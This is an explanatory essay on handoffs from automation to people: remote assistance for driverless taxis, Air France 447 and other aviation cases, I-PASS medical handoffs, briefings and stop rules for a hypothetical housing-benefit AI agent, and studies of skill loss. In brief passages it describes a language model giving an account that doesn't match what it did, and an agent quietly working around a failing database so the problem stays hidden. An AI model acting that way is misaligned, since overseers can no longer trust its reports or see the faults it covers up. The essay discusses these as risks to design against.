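A driverless taxi can't rely on its passenger to take over, because the passenger may be drunk, a child or sitting in the back seat. Most companies use remote assistance instead, in which an employee elsewhere looks through the car's cameras and advises the software. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, an assistant might confirm which lane traffic cones have closed, or suggest a path around them. The software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. In remote driving, by contrast, the person steers and brakes from a distance, so even a short delay in the video can be dangerous.

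Remote assistance lets a few people support many cars, as long as the cars don't all need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left about 130,000 homes and businesses without electricity and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions, some of them blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for an assistant to confirm that it was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up.

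An example with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 taxis each request help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. That is 500 requests an hour, or a little over four people's work, so ten assistants can cope easily. If the power then fails, each moving taxi reaches a dark junction every two minutes and requests help at one in ten of them. The fleet at first makes 3,000 requests an hour, but ten assistants can answer only 1,200. After ten minutes, more than 200 taxis are waiting. Because waiting taxis make no new requests, the queue eventually stops growing, but by then about 600 taxis are standing still.

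An operator that planned for the average number of requests would have thought ten assistants were more than enough. Keeping 25 on duty all year for a rare blackout would be expensive, and a bigger blackout could overwhelm even them. Reducing the number of requests makes more sense. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. An operator can also stop sending cars into the affected area. The cars still need a fallback that works without the assistants, because the power cut that puts out the traffic lights may also disrupt the phone network.

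### When stopping is the dangerous choice

The ISO standard *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest fallbacks, stopping in a straight line and stopping within the lane. Both stops require little capability from a damaged car, but they can leave it in the way of traffic.

If a car has stopped in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, a driver coming round at 130 km/h might first see it from 150 metres away. A driver who reacts in two seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 181 metres to stop, and so would hit the stopped car at roughly 69 km/h. This is a good reason for Regulation 157 to allow speeds above 60 km/h only in cars that can change lanes during the fallback, which gives them a chance of reaching the hard shoulder.

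A stop can also be dangerous on a level crossing, in a tunnel full of smoke or in front of a fire station. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained repeatedly about driverless cars that had stopped in the way of its crews. Firefighters at the scene need a quick way to move such a car, since a remote assistant may take too long to answer. But moving isn't always safer than staying put. Cruise's taxi, for example, pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. A car that has hit something should normally stay where it is until somebody knows what it hit.

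The housing office faces a similar choice. Suppose its software can't decide whether to renew a tenant's benefit and passes the file to a caseworker. If the tenant's payments end on the 31st and nobody has picked up the file by then, leaving it in the queue has the same effect as a refusal. The safer fallback is to keep paying for another month, at an average cost of €300, and alert a manager.

The office should also send such files to caseworkers early enough to allow for slow cases. If a file takes caseworkers three days on average but one in a hundred takes 15, the software has to hand over each renewal more than 15 days before the payments end. Even that won't be enough if the wage register fails and all 400 of a day's applications join the queue together, so the office should decide in advance which files caseworkers will take first, starting with those of people about to lose their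 homes.

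## What the person taking over needs to know

A caseworker who takes over a file in good time can still make the wrong decision if the software hasn't shown what it did and why it stopped. The best-documented handoff of this kind happened on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. Less than four hours later, its autopilot switched itself off. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and 23 seconds after that, killing everyone.

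### Air France 447

An airliner measures its speed with pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report of July 2012 that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes. The computers detected that the speed readings disagreed and disconnected the autopilot, then the automatic thrust. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The computers also switched the flight controls from "normal law", in which software keeps the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacked that protection.

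The captain was taking a scheduled rest. One co-pilot was flying and the other was monitoring.

| Time since disconnection | The aircraft | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Level at about 35,000 feet | Hear the autopilot warning; one co-pilot takes the controls and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | Climbing | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | Still climbing, about 50 knots slower | The left-hand display shows a correct speed again |
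| 46 seconds | Close to stalling; soon peaks at about 38,000 feet | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds; neither pilot mentions it |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | Back at about 35,000 feet, falling 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns; the stall warning stops |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | Hits the sea | |

Several of the aircraft's computers had detected the fault, but the cockpit display listed only its consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The pilots received no message that the speed readings disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which could make a pilot worry about flying too fast and pull the nose up to slow down.

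A better message alone might not have saved them. The pilots worked out within 11 seconds that they had lost their speed readings, but they still didn't start the procedure for that fault. They had practised it in the simulator without the stream of messages they now faced. So they needed a message that linked the fault to an action, such as "Speeds unreliable: hold normal pitch and thrust." The BEA recommended that Europe's aviation regulator study a dedicated warning, but it also blamed the crew's lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude, which no message could make up for.

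The stall warning was worse than no warning. Whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the data the warning depended on, so it stopped in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right action, the data became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose back up.

The captain's return was a second handoff, this time between people, and it went no better. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. He had missed the climb, and the aircraft was now passing close to the altitude at which he had left it, so the altimeter gave him little clue. He needed to hear that the airspeed readings had failed, that the aircraft had climbed 3,000 feet and that the stall warning had been sounding for almost a minute, though it may already have been too late.

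### What is the automation controlling?

Four years later, in clear weather, an Asiana Airlines crew lost track of what their automation was doing. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how their Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too high on 6 July 2013. The pilot selected an autopilot mode to bring it down faster, but the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into a mode called HOLD.

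In HOLD, the throttle does not control the aircraft's speed. None of the three pilots watching the instruments noticed the change. At about 200 feet they realised they were too low and slow, but they didn't abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

Engineers call this mode confusion, which means that a person acts sensibly for a mode the system isn't in. Asiana admitted that its crew had failed to monitor the speed, but it argued, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, that the pilots had reasonably expected the throttle to maintain it. The NTSB put the crew's mistakes first among the causes. It also found that the system's complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's poor descriptions of it had made such a mistake more likely. Of these causes, a designer can address only the complexity and the descriptions.

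Mode confusion probably played a part over the Atlantic too. The A330 has a flight director, a pair of green bars that show the pilot where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then came back automatically in a different mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot may have followed them, and asked the regulator to consider requiring crews to switch the bars back on manually.

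The housing office could run into the same problem with a label such as "assisted mode". Suppose the software in this mode still calculates scores but no longer sends letters. A caseworker who doesn't know that will approve a claim and assume the software has notified the applicant. The screen should show both what the software is doing and what it isn't: "Calculating scores. Not sending letters."

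### Trouble that builds quietly, then arrives all at once

Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. In February 1985, one engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by turning the controls further and further against the uneven thrust. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. American investigators found that the captain had been preoccupied with the engine and the falling airspeed, failed to monitor the flight instruments properly, and relied too much on the autopilot.

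An AI agent can hide a failing database in the same way. Suppose that 5% of the housing office's searches by national identity number time out on Monday and 40% on Thursday. After each timeout, the agent searches by name and date of birth instead. The office still decides 400 applications a day, so the manager's screen shows nothing wrong, but the agent is assigning a stranger's wages to more and more applicants. The software should therefore report how many searches it repeated and how many weak matches it accepted, along with its results. A warning when 10% of searches timed out would have reached the manager days before the database failed completely.

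When a failing automated system hands over control, its alarms tend to sound close together. On Flight 447, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot's disconnection and the long stall warning. For 34 of those seconds, another alarm sounded because the plane had left its assigned altitude. One of the crew eventually pressed a lit button, perhaps to stop the noise, but the button that would have silenced it was the unlit one next to it.

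If the wage register fails at 9:12, the office's software should send caseworkers a single alert rather than one for each application it can't finish. The alert should read, "Wage register down since 9:12. 140 applications waiting, six due today." Caseworkers then know the cause and can start with the six.

### Bumpless transfer

Control engineers solved part of the handoff problem decades ago with bumpless transfer, which keeps the manual setting matched to the automatic one so that the output doesn't jump when an operator switches to manual. Without it, an automatic controller might be heating a building with a hot-water valve 70% open while the manual dial is still set to 40%. If an operator then switched to manual, the valve would jump to 40% and the building would start to cool.

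Going back to automatic takes a little arithmetic. A common type of controller sets the valve by adding two terms:

valve opening = *K* × *e* + *I*

Here *e* is the gap between the desired and actual temperature, *K* is how strongly the controller reacts to that gap, and *I* is a correction the controller builds up over time. Suppose the building is 5 degrees too cold and *K* is 2 percentage points per degree, so *Ke* is 10. If *I* is still 20 from an earlier day, the valve will jump from 70% to 30%. To prevent that, the controller sets *I* to 70 − 10 = 60 just before the switch.

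Bumpless transfer can be smooth and still leave the wrong setting in place, as it did on Flight 447. The automation had just cut the A330's engine power because the crew wanted to slow down slightly. When the automatic thrust disconnected, it locked the engines at that temporary setting, about 84% on the cockpit gauge, but level flight needed 95%. The autopilot had also been correcting for turbulence, and within two seconds of its disconnection the aircraft rolled 8.4 degrees without anyone touching the controls.

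The person taking over needs to know what a setting was for as well as its value. If the housing office's agent has entered an income of €1,490 while it waits to check a wage entry, the caseworker should find that figure in the file, marked as provisional.

### How hospitals hand over patients

Hospital doctors hand over at every change of shift, and researchers have tested whether a standard briefing makes patients safer. The best-known format is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back.

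*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports a trial of the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months training the junior doctors, then counted again for six months at the same time of year as the first count. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took 2.5 minutes per patient after the training, compared with 2.4 before.

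The trial had no comparison group, so something else might have improved in the meantime. But the rate of unpreventable injuries barely changed, which suggests the wards hadn't simply received healthier patients. The nurses who looked for errors knew whether the training had happened, but the two doctors who classified each incident did not.

The benefit was also uneven. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, though handoffs improved at all nine. One hospital, which cut its errors from 276 to 121, accounts for more than two-fifths of the total reduction. Without it, the overall rate would have fallen by about 17% rather than 23%. And because the hospitals introduced the format together with workshops, role-play, observation by senior doctors and a poster campaign, nobody can tell how much the format itself contributed.

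Later evidence also supports structured handoffs, with an important exception. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handoff Program* covers 32 hospitals and many specialties, where reported harm linked to handoffs fell by 47% (Healthcare Innovation, *Study*, 2022). The hospitals took part in two 17-month waves between 2015 and 2017 (ACP Hospitalist, *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation*, 2022). However, the junior doctors reported the harm themselves and knew about the programme. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that better handoffs lasted for 18 months among orthopaedic surgeons, but detected no significant change in readmissions or in several complications. A structured briefing probably reduces harm caused by poor communication, but it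 can't do much about harm with other causes.

### What changes when software hands over

Two doctors share a vocabulary, but software often reports problems in terms that only its developers understand. *Beyond Prompt-to-App* (Kadir, Liow and colleagues, 2026) traces six attempts to build classroom apps with an AI system that takes instructions in ordinary language. Four attempts, all from one account, produced nothing usable, and the system's repair messages didn't explain its internal terms well enough to help a teacher revise the design. Two other drafts passed an automatic check on packaging and security even though another part of the system flagged concerns about them. Six attempts are too few to show how common such failures are, but they show why a briefing that reports a pass should also include what the system checked.

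Doctors also change shifts at a fixed hour, when most of their patients are fairly stable. Software tends to hand over at the worst moment, when it meets a problem it can't handle. It may also hand over hundreds of cases at once, whereas a doctor in the I-PASS trial typically handed over about a dozen patients.

An incoming doctor can ask the outgoing doctor "Are you worried about her?" and learn something from a pause before the answer. A crashed program can't answer questions, and a language model may give a fluent account that doesn't match what it did. Ordinary code should therefore copy the facts in a briefing straight from the log, with the model's own explanation kept separate and labelled.

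The repeat-back needs changing too. A doctor hears at once if a colleague has misunderstood, but clicking "I have read this" doesn't show that a caseworker has understood. The software could instead have the caseworker enter the next step and its date, then compare the date with the deadline in the file.

### When an agent should stop and ask

An AI agent makes these problems harder because it acts many times before anyone checks its work. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's errors can accumulate from step to step and that some of its actions may be impossible to undo. The survey found inadequate human oversight of agents in all four fields it examined, including power grids and communication networks.

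Under a simple rule, the agent should ask a person when *p* × *C* is greater than *h*, where *p* is the chance that its next step is wrong, *C* is the cost of that mistake and *h* is the cost of asking. Suppose asking takes ten minutes of a caseworker's time, which costs €6, and a wrongful refusal costs an applicant €1,200. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5%. If the mistake is a misfiled document that costs €3 to fix, the agent should never ask.

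The agent has to estimate *p* and may be confidently wrong, so the office needs some fixed rules that don't depend on the agent's confidence. The agent should stop before any step that nobody can undo, when two sources disagree about a fact that would change the result, when it would need a permission it doesn't have, and when an applicant asks for a person. It should also stop after a set number of failed attempts instead of trying to work around the obstacle.

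Asking caseworkers about everything would be no safer, because they would soon approve requests without reading them. Three ten-minute questions about each of the day's 400 applications would take 200 hours, and the twenty caseworkers have 128 between them.

Experiments from 2025 suggest that agents gain a lot from asking users for missing information but are bad at judging when to ask. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents incomplete bug reports and a simulated user who knew the missing details. Agents that asked did much better, but they struggled to tell incomplete reports from complete ones. When Mozannar and colleagues tested Microsoft's *Magentic-UI*, a simulated user with extra information raised the system's success rate from 30% to 52%. The system asked that user for help in only about 10% of tasks, although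 it also relied on the user for some final answers.

The models in both experiments are now old, and newer ones may time their questions better. The simulated users are a more lasting problem because they never get tired, never resent an interruption and don't have to work out what the agent has been doing for the past hour. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a caseworker could take over successfully.

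### Leaving the case in a safe state

Before an agent hands over, it should finish or undo any step in progress. For the housing office, a safe state means that existing payments continue, draft letters stay unsent and no action is scheduled to run automatically. If the agent has scheduled a refusal for midnight and a caseworker opens the file the next morning, the caseworker will be too late to stop it.

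Sometimes the agent can't tell whether a step succeeded. If it orders a payment and the connection fails before the bank replies, the money may or may not have been sent, and trying again could pay the tenant twice. The agent should check with the bank if it can. Otherwise, it should hand over the payment marked "unknown", not "failed".

Only one party at a time should be able to change a case. On Flight 447, the monitoring pilot announced that he was taking the controls, and the other pilot took them back almost immediately without saying so. Later, both moved their sidesticks at once, and on an A330 neither pilot can easily see what the other's hand is doing. When a caseworker takes over a case, the software should withdraw the agent's permission to edit it, and only the caseworker should be able to restore that permission.

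### Two briefings for one case

Return to the woman whose application the office refused in March. Suppose that the agent, having found the €640 of wages through a weak match, had stopped and handed the case to a caseworker. A bad briefing might read:

"HB-2026-016931 requires manual review. Reason: MATCH_CONF_LOW. Score 43, threshold 45. Suggested outcome: refuse. Log attached (212 entries)."

All of it is accurate. But the caseworker can't tell which match is in doubt, whether the woman has already had a letter or how long the case can wait. The one part that is easy to use is the suggestion to refuse, so a busy caseworker will probably use it. A good briefing for the same case would look like this:

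| Part | Briefing |
|---|---|
| Goal | Decide whether this applicant qualifies for housing benefit. |
| Actions taken | Read her payslip: €850 a month. Searched the wage register by identity number twice; both searches timed out. Searched by name and date of birth; found another €640 a month. |
| What is irreversible | No letter sent and no decision made. The search has already opened a wage record that may belong to someone else. |
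| What is uncertain | Whether the €640 is hers. The employer is not on her form. With it, she scores 43 (refuse). Without it, she scores 61 (approve). |
| Deadline | Decision due 17 March. Her rent is due on 1 April. |
| Next step | Repeat the search by identity number. If it fails again, phone her and ask about the employer. |
| Who has control | You do. The agent can read this file but not change it. |

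It takes less than a minute to read. It gives both scores and recommends neither, because the choice between them depends on a fact the caseworker can check with one phone call. The "next step" ends with a contingency plan, an element borrowed from I-PASS, so the case won't stall if the register is still down.

The same format works when a customer-service chatbot transfers a caller to an employee. The employee should receive the caller's goal, what the chatbot has tried and anything it has promised, so the caller doesn't have to repeat the story. The caller needs a briefing too. If the woman had been talking to the office's chatbot, it should have told her that a caseworker now had her file, that the office was unsure about one employer, and that she would have an answer by 17 March. She might well have replied that she had never worked for that employer.

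## Measuring whether people are losing the skill

A good briefing identifies the wage entry in doubt, but the caseworker still has to know what to do about it. Caseworkers who have relied on the software for years may have forgotten, and those hired last year may never have learned.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why automation tends to cause this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operators still have to do the jobs the designer couldn't automate, watch the machine, and take over when it fails.

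Skills fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the process for a long time may be a beginner again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. Since people usually take over when something has gone wrong, they need more skill than usual after lack of practice has left them with less.

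Knowledge fades in a similar way. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so lectures are not enough without practical exercises. In 1983, former manual operators were monitoring many of the new systems, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems depended on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. She also suggested that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

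Most of this is reasoning rather than measurement. It contains two separate predictions, that experienced people will lose skills and that newcomers will never learn them. Researchers have since tested both, though rarely in the same study.

### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a display showing them how to move the controls, then by hand without the display.

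The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in five of 48 cases when flying by hand without the display, and in one of 48 on autopilot. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised flying that way.

The pilots found it much harder to keep track of the flight. When they had to navigate by radio beacon instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they hadn't forgotten how to work the equipment. They made the worst mistakes when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

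The researchers also blocked the simulated speed probes, as ice had probably done on Air France 447. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, and 15 identified the problem. But 15 also let the aircraft get close enough to a stall to trigger the warning, and eight of them triggered it at least four times. Noticing a fault, identifying it and dealing with it seem to be partly separate skills, and nearly all the pilots would have passed a test of diagnosis alone.

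Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% when it wasn't. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the automation lose the skill, but with 16 people it is hard to rule out that weaker navigators pay less attention.

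A larger weakness of the study is that nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation. The pilots said they had once been well trained in beacon navigation and never practised it now, so they had probably lost some skill, but the experiment measured only how they performed on the day. An older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, published in 1971, did have a baseline. They trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots mostly kept their hand skills but got significantly worse at the mental side of instrument flying.

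### Recent practice or long experience?

If unused skills fade, recent practice should matter more than a long career. Ebbatson tested this on 66 Boeing 737 pilots in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (2009). Each pilot had to fly a simulated approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine shut down, then abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway.

Total flying hours did not predict any measure of performance. The number of manual approaches a pilot had flown in the previous month predicted several, most importantly how steadily the pilot held the aircraft's speed. That correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the variation in speed control between pilots. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations could be due to chance, but this one was fairly strong.

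All 66 pilots had just passed their annual licence check, yet an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable but notably weak at flying by hand. A pass-or-fail check can therefore miss a good deal of decline. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15.

Pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, so they may practise hand-flying more because they are already good at it. That explanation is less likely when airline schedules create the differences in practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann compared 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. The short-haul pilots had each made about 16 landings in the previous month, and the long-haul pilots two to four. The long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately, and recent practice again predicted accuracy better than total experience or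 time since flight school.

The study included captains and first officers from both fleets, which makes it easier to separate the effect of practice from that of age. The long-haul first officers were about 36 on average, younger than the short-haul captains, but had made far fewer recent landings. The study could not separate the effect of practice from that of the aircraft, because the short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the much heavier A340. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) acknowledge this problem in *Stirring the Pot*, but point out that Airbus designed the two aircraft to handle alike.

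*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, reports a more dramatic figure. Seven of 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the limits for a pilot's licence, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers. But the captains were 20 years older on average. The two studies also seem to share many pilots, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

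The apparent conflict between these results and the finding that hand skills last probably comes mainly from what the researchers counted. Casner's team recorded errors large enough to matter in normal operations, while the Airbus studies measured small deviations from an ideal path. Hand skills apparently get rusty without disappearing, and the ability to keep track of a situation declines more.

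The housing office should worry about the second kind. A caseworker hardly needs hand skills but must remember what is still missing from a file, notice that two records may belong to different people, and work out what that means for the claim.

### Finding polyps without the AI

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors usually measure quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

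Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not others, so the researchers could see how doctors did without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years in the profession. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found them in 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

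With the AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That was slightly lower than the rate before the AI arrived, although the difference could be chance. A manager who looked only at the later months would conclude that the AI had raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%.

This result calls for caution because the study looked back at existing records and had no comparison group of centres without the AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the centres performed nearly twice as many of the examinations in the study as before. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on some other factors,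 such as how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas (arguably the more worrying kind) found per examination hardly changed.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something they have done for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on the AI may become less focused and motivated without it. The patient is no better off either way, but a doctor who has stopped looking carefully may recover much faster than one who no longer recognises a flat adenoma.

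*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors were losing skills in this way. A Norwegian trial has since tested the same idea with a different design. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

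| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

This result is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish one. The experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23% within the trial's margin of error, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The trial also took much longer than the Polish study, so doctors had time to improve for other reasons. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone.

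If they are right, the housing office would still have little reason to be reassured. When its software fails one morning, the caseworkers will have relied on it until the evening before. They will therefore be in much the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI, except that the doctors had such days regularly.

### People who never learned

A newcomer who has always worked with the software has no earlier skill to lose. Friedrich (2021) cites a concern from 1995 that pilots who train on highly automated aircraft may never get the chance to become good at flying by hand. Studies of programmers and students provide better evidence about this problem than aviation does, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help.

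In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

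People in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do well in the quiz, and those who had it write the code tended to do badly. But they chose their own approach, and more curious programmers may learn more whatever tool they use. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would know after a year on the job.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a larger experiment that compared two versions of the tool. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version designed to give hints rather than answers, or no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but the students who had used it then did 17% worse than the no-AI group in an exam taken without AI. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%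 and left exam results about the same as with no AI. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both AI groups were learning unusually fast.

Newer trials have mixed results. In a Harvard experiment published in 2025 by Gregory Kestin and colleagues, physics students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class on the same material. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Grace Liu and colleagues, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people did worse without it, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so at least part of that gap must come from people trying less hard, as it may have in Poland.

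The chatbots in the earlier experiments are long out of date. Better ones may explain more clearly, but they also give learners even less reason to struggle through a problem alone.

### Testing twenty caseworkers

The housing office needs to take its first measurement before the software goes live, because it can't get one later. It could give each caseworker 40 old applications with known answers to decide without the software. If each application takes half an hour, the test will use 400 hours of staff time, a little over 1% of the year's total. The office can then repeat the test every six months with new cases of similar difficulty.

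Measuring skill loss also requires a comparison group, because scores can change for reasons other than the software. Suppose ten caseworkers start using the software in January and ten continue to decide claims by hand until July. The table shows the share of test cases each group gets right.

| Group | December | June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the software since January | 90% | 80% | −10 points |
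| Still deciding by hand | 90% | 86% | −4 points |

The second group's score fell too, perhaps because the June cases were harder or the rules had changed, so the best estimate of the software's effect is a loss of six points, not ten. With 400 decisions per group in each test, the margin of error is about seven points, so the six-point loss could be due to chance. Combining results from four offices of the same size running the same test could halve the margin. For a single caseworker with 40 cases, the margin is about 11 points, which is far too wide for ranking people.

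Results with the software switched on can't replace a test of caseworkers working without it. Suppose the software decides 95% of cases correctly and caseworkers accept whatever it proposes. The office will get 95% right whether the caseworkers could manage 90% alone or only 60%. The office should still track that figure because it measures how applicants are faring today, but it won't show how they would fare if the software failed.

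The office should compare each caseworker with their own earlier score, because the average can fall without anybody losing skill. If five of the twenty retire and their replacements score 66% while the other fifteen stay at 90%, the office average drops from 90% to 84%. Giving the fifteen more practice would not raise the newcomers' scores. The newcomers have no baseline from before the software, so the fairest comparison is with earlier recruits after the same time in the job, or with recruits in a city that still trains people to do the work by hand.

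The test's contents matter as much as who takes it. Casner's team switched off the cockpit's fault warnings without telling the pilots, which showed who would check a second instrument unprompted. The housing office could include a file in which the register lists someone else's wages, and another that a colleague has left half-finished. It should record whether the caseworker looked at the register entry and took the right next step, as well as whether the final answer was correct, since a caseworker can reach the right answer by luck or because most refusals are right anyway.

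Volunteers would probably score better than the office as a whole, so everyone should take the test, or a random sample if time is short. Asking caseworkers how confident they feel is no substitute for testing them. Haslbeck and Kirchner's paper describes an earlier study in which pilots rated their own flying more highly than their simulator performance justified.

People also tend to do better when they know someone is testing them, so an announced test shows what caseworkers can do when they try, but not how well they usually work. To measure that, the office can withhold the software's proposal on a few randomly chosen live claims each week and have a colleague check the results before any letter goes out. If caseworkers do well in the announced test but badly on the live claims, they probably still have the skill but have stopped using it. If they do badly on both, they may have lost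 the skill, which is harder to fix.

### Which skills can safely go?

An office that tried to preserve every old skill would waste a lot of time. Few people regret that clerks no longer add long columns of figures by hand, and practising it would take time away from applicants. The same objection applies to some of the aviation evidence. Navigating by radio beacon matters less as aircraft carry more independent ways of finding their position, so a pilot who is bad at it may be no danger to anyone. It is more worrying that Casner's pilots lost track of where they were and what came next.

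Bainbridge's paper suggests starting with what happens if the automation fails. If the system can shut itself down cheaply and safely, people may not need the skill to keep it running. If a failure will cause harm within seconds, even a well-practised person couldn't step in fast enough, so the response has to be automatic. If an automatic response is impossible and the possible harm is unacceptable, she argues, nobody should build the system. People most need to keep their skills when the system can't shut down cheaply and safely but a person has time to help.

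For the housing office, the question is whether someone could relearn a skill, or find another person who has it, before an applicant is harmed. The office can hire someone to translate a foreign payslip within a day. But if a new caseworker needs three months to learn how to decide what counts as income, and a tenant's payments stop in two weeks, the office needs people who already know how.

A skill can also be worth keeping while the software is working, because people need it to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor who can find polyps only where the AI draws a box will miss any polyp the AI misses. Caseworkers who review appeals need to keep their skills for the same reason.

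It is hardest to decide whether to leave a skill to software when other skills may depend on it. Ordinary code adds up a household's income perfectly, but doing it by hand may teach caseworkers to spot errors. A caseworker who has done it a few hundred times may see at once that €1,490 is odd for someone with an €850 payslip, while a colleague who has only read the totals may miss it. The gap on error-finding questions in Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that this could happen, though nobody seems to have tested it on caseworkers. The office could test it by having half of its next recruits add up incomes by hand for their first month, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches a year later.

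## Practice that keeps people able to work without the system

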